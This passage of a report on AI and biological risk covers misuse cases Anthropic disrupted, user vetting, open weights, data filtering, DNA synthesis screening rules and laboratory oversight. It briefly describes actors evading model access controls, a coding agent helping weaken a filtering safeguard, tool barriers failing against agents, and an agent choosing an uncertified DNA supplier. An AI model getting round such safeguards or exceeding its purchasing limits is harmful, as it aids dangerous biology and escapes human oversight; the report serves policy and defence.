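Anthropic made the case for such checks in September 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that, over about nine months, the company disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research, which enhances pathogens in order to study them. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern do significant dual-use research and routinely evade its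 access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. It acknowledged that intent is hard to judge from requests.

The cases also show the limits of vetting. A state can give its scientists real affiliations and plausible projects, and a verified researcher can still misuse a model or lose control of an account. Honest researchers at small companies or little-known universities may struggle to qualify. Vetting probably works best against lone novices, who have no institution to vouch for them, and less well against organised groups.

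### Controlling the release of tools

A developer that runs a biological AI tool on its own servers can vet users and withdraw access later, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy and modify them. ReproBAIT weakens the case for relying on private weights as a safeguard, at least for simpler tools whose training data are available.

Some developers leave dangerous data out of a tool's training to make it worse at harmful tasks while keeping it useful for others. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) finds this effective and selective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the tool further. Righetti and colleagues showed that a coding agent could help a person without a biology background weaken one such safeguard, though they judged the risk from that tool to be low. RAND's *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez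 and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers built into tools to keep agents out were ineffective against current agents.

Filtering still slows misuse and has little effect on most legitimate users. But if agents keep making it easier to write and modify software, safeguards that depend on coding being difficult will become less effective. Righetti and colleagues therefore want developers to vet the users of powerful tools, and governments to restrict access to the most worrying new data on pathogens. They also cite an estimate that developers had run biosecurity tests on fewer than 2.5% of biological AI tool releases.

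### Checks on synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order, and some laboratories make it on site with benchtop machines. Synthesis turns a digital design into physical material, so a check at that point doesn't depend on which model or tool produced the design. Suppliers can compare the ordered sequence with known sequences of concern and verify the customer's identity.

Edward You, who worked on the first US guidance as an FBI agent, describes these as two questions: what people are ordering, and with what intent. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the officials and scientists who wrote the voluntary 2010 guidance addressed the first question much more than the second.

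The United States issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, sets out its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

- Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify customers, screen every order above a minimum length, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
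- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers.
- Violations can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for more.

The policy is being phased in and takes full effect in October 2027, so much of it was not yet operating in December 2026. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government page, the previous framework already made screened purchases a condition of federal funding. The new policy adds independent verification and penalties. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on *Science*'s coverage, therefore overstates the change a little when it describes a move from voluntary practice to a firm requirement.

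The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to the whole market, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA have called for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NIST also has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding, the bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science*.

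The UK government's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require suppliers to screen, but it is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Either position could have changed during 2026, so suppliers and laboratories should confirm the current rules with their national authority. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

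Screening has false alarms too. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and genetic material to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.

A US laboratory with federal funding should require approval for any purchase its agent proposes. An agent that searches for the cheapest supplier may pick one without certification, and under the new policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

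### Oversight of the laboratory

The last check is a review of the experiment itself. Biosafety committees already review some research for accidental hazards, and reviewers can also consider whether the results could help someone cause harm. A US policy of July 2026 puts more weight on that question. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, says its principles are to rule out research that is too risky, require risk assessment across all biomedical research, and hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

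Such oversight works only on people who belong to an institution or use somebody else's laboratory. Righetti and colleagues want it to cover cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. A cloud laboratory can check the customer and the protocol before its robots start, but a person with a private laboratory can avoid review by not applying for it.

### How urgent is the risk?

Bettelheim and Owens cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon or will within two to three years. They were most concerned about less skilled actors. The survey measures opinion, and the trial evidence on novices is weaker than its results might suggest. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that the public needs to know that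 somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

People who stress practical barriers point to the Active Site trial, in which nearly everyone failed despite a stocked laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) counters that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The two sides disagree mostly about how fast the barrier will fall. Better models will help novices if those in the trial failed mainly because the models misled them, but much less if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill. The reanalysis suggests that both causes mattered, and only a new trial with current models could show how much of the barrier remains.

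You thinks that the debate gives too little attention to defence and that people should spend at least as much effort on how AI can improve biosecurity. Righetti and colleagues, who consider the risk urgent, agree that AI could help DNA screening recognise unfamiliar designs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, quoted by 王, supports screening but regards it as one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would also save lives in a natural epidemic, so the case for them doesn't depend on who is right about AI.
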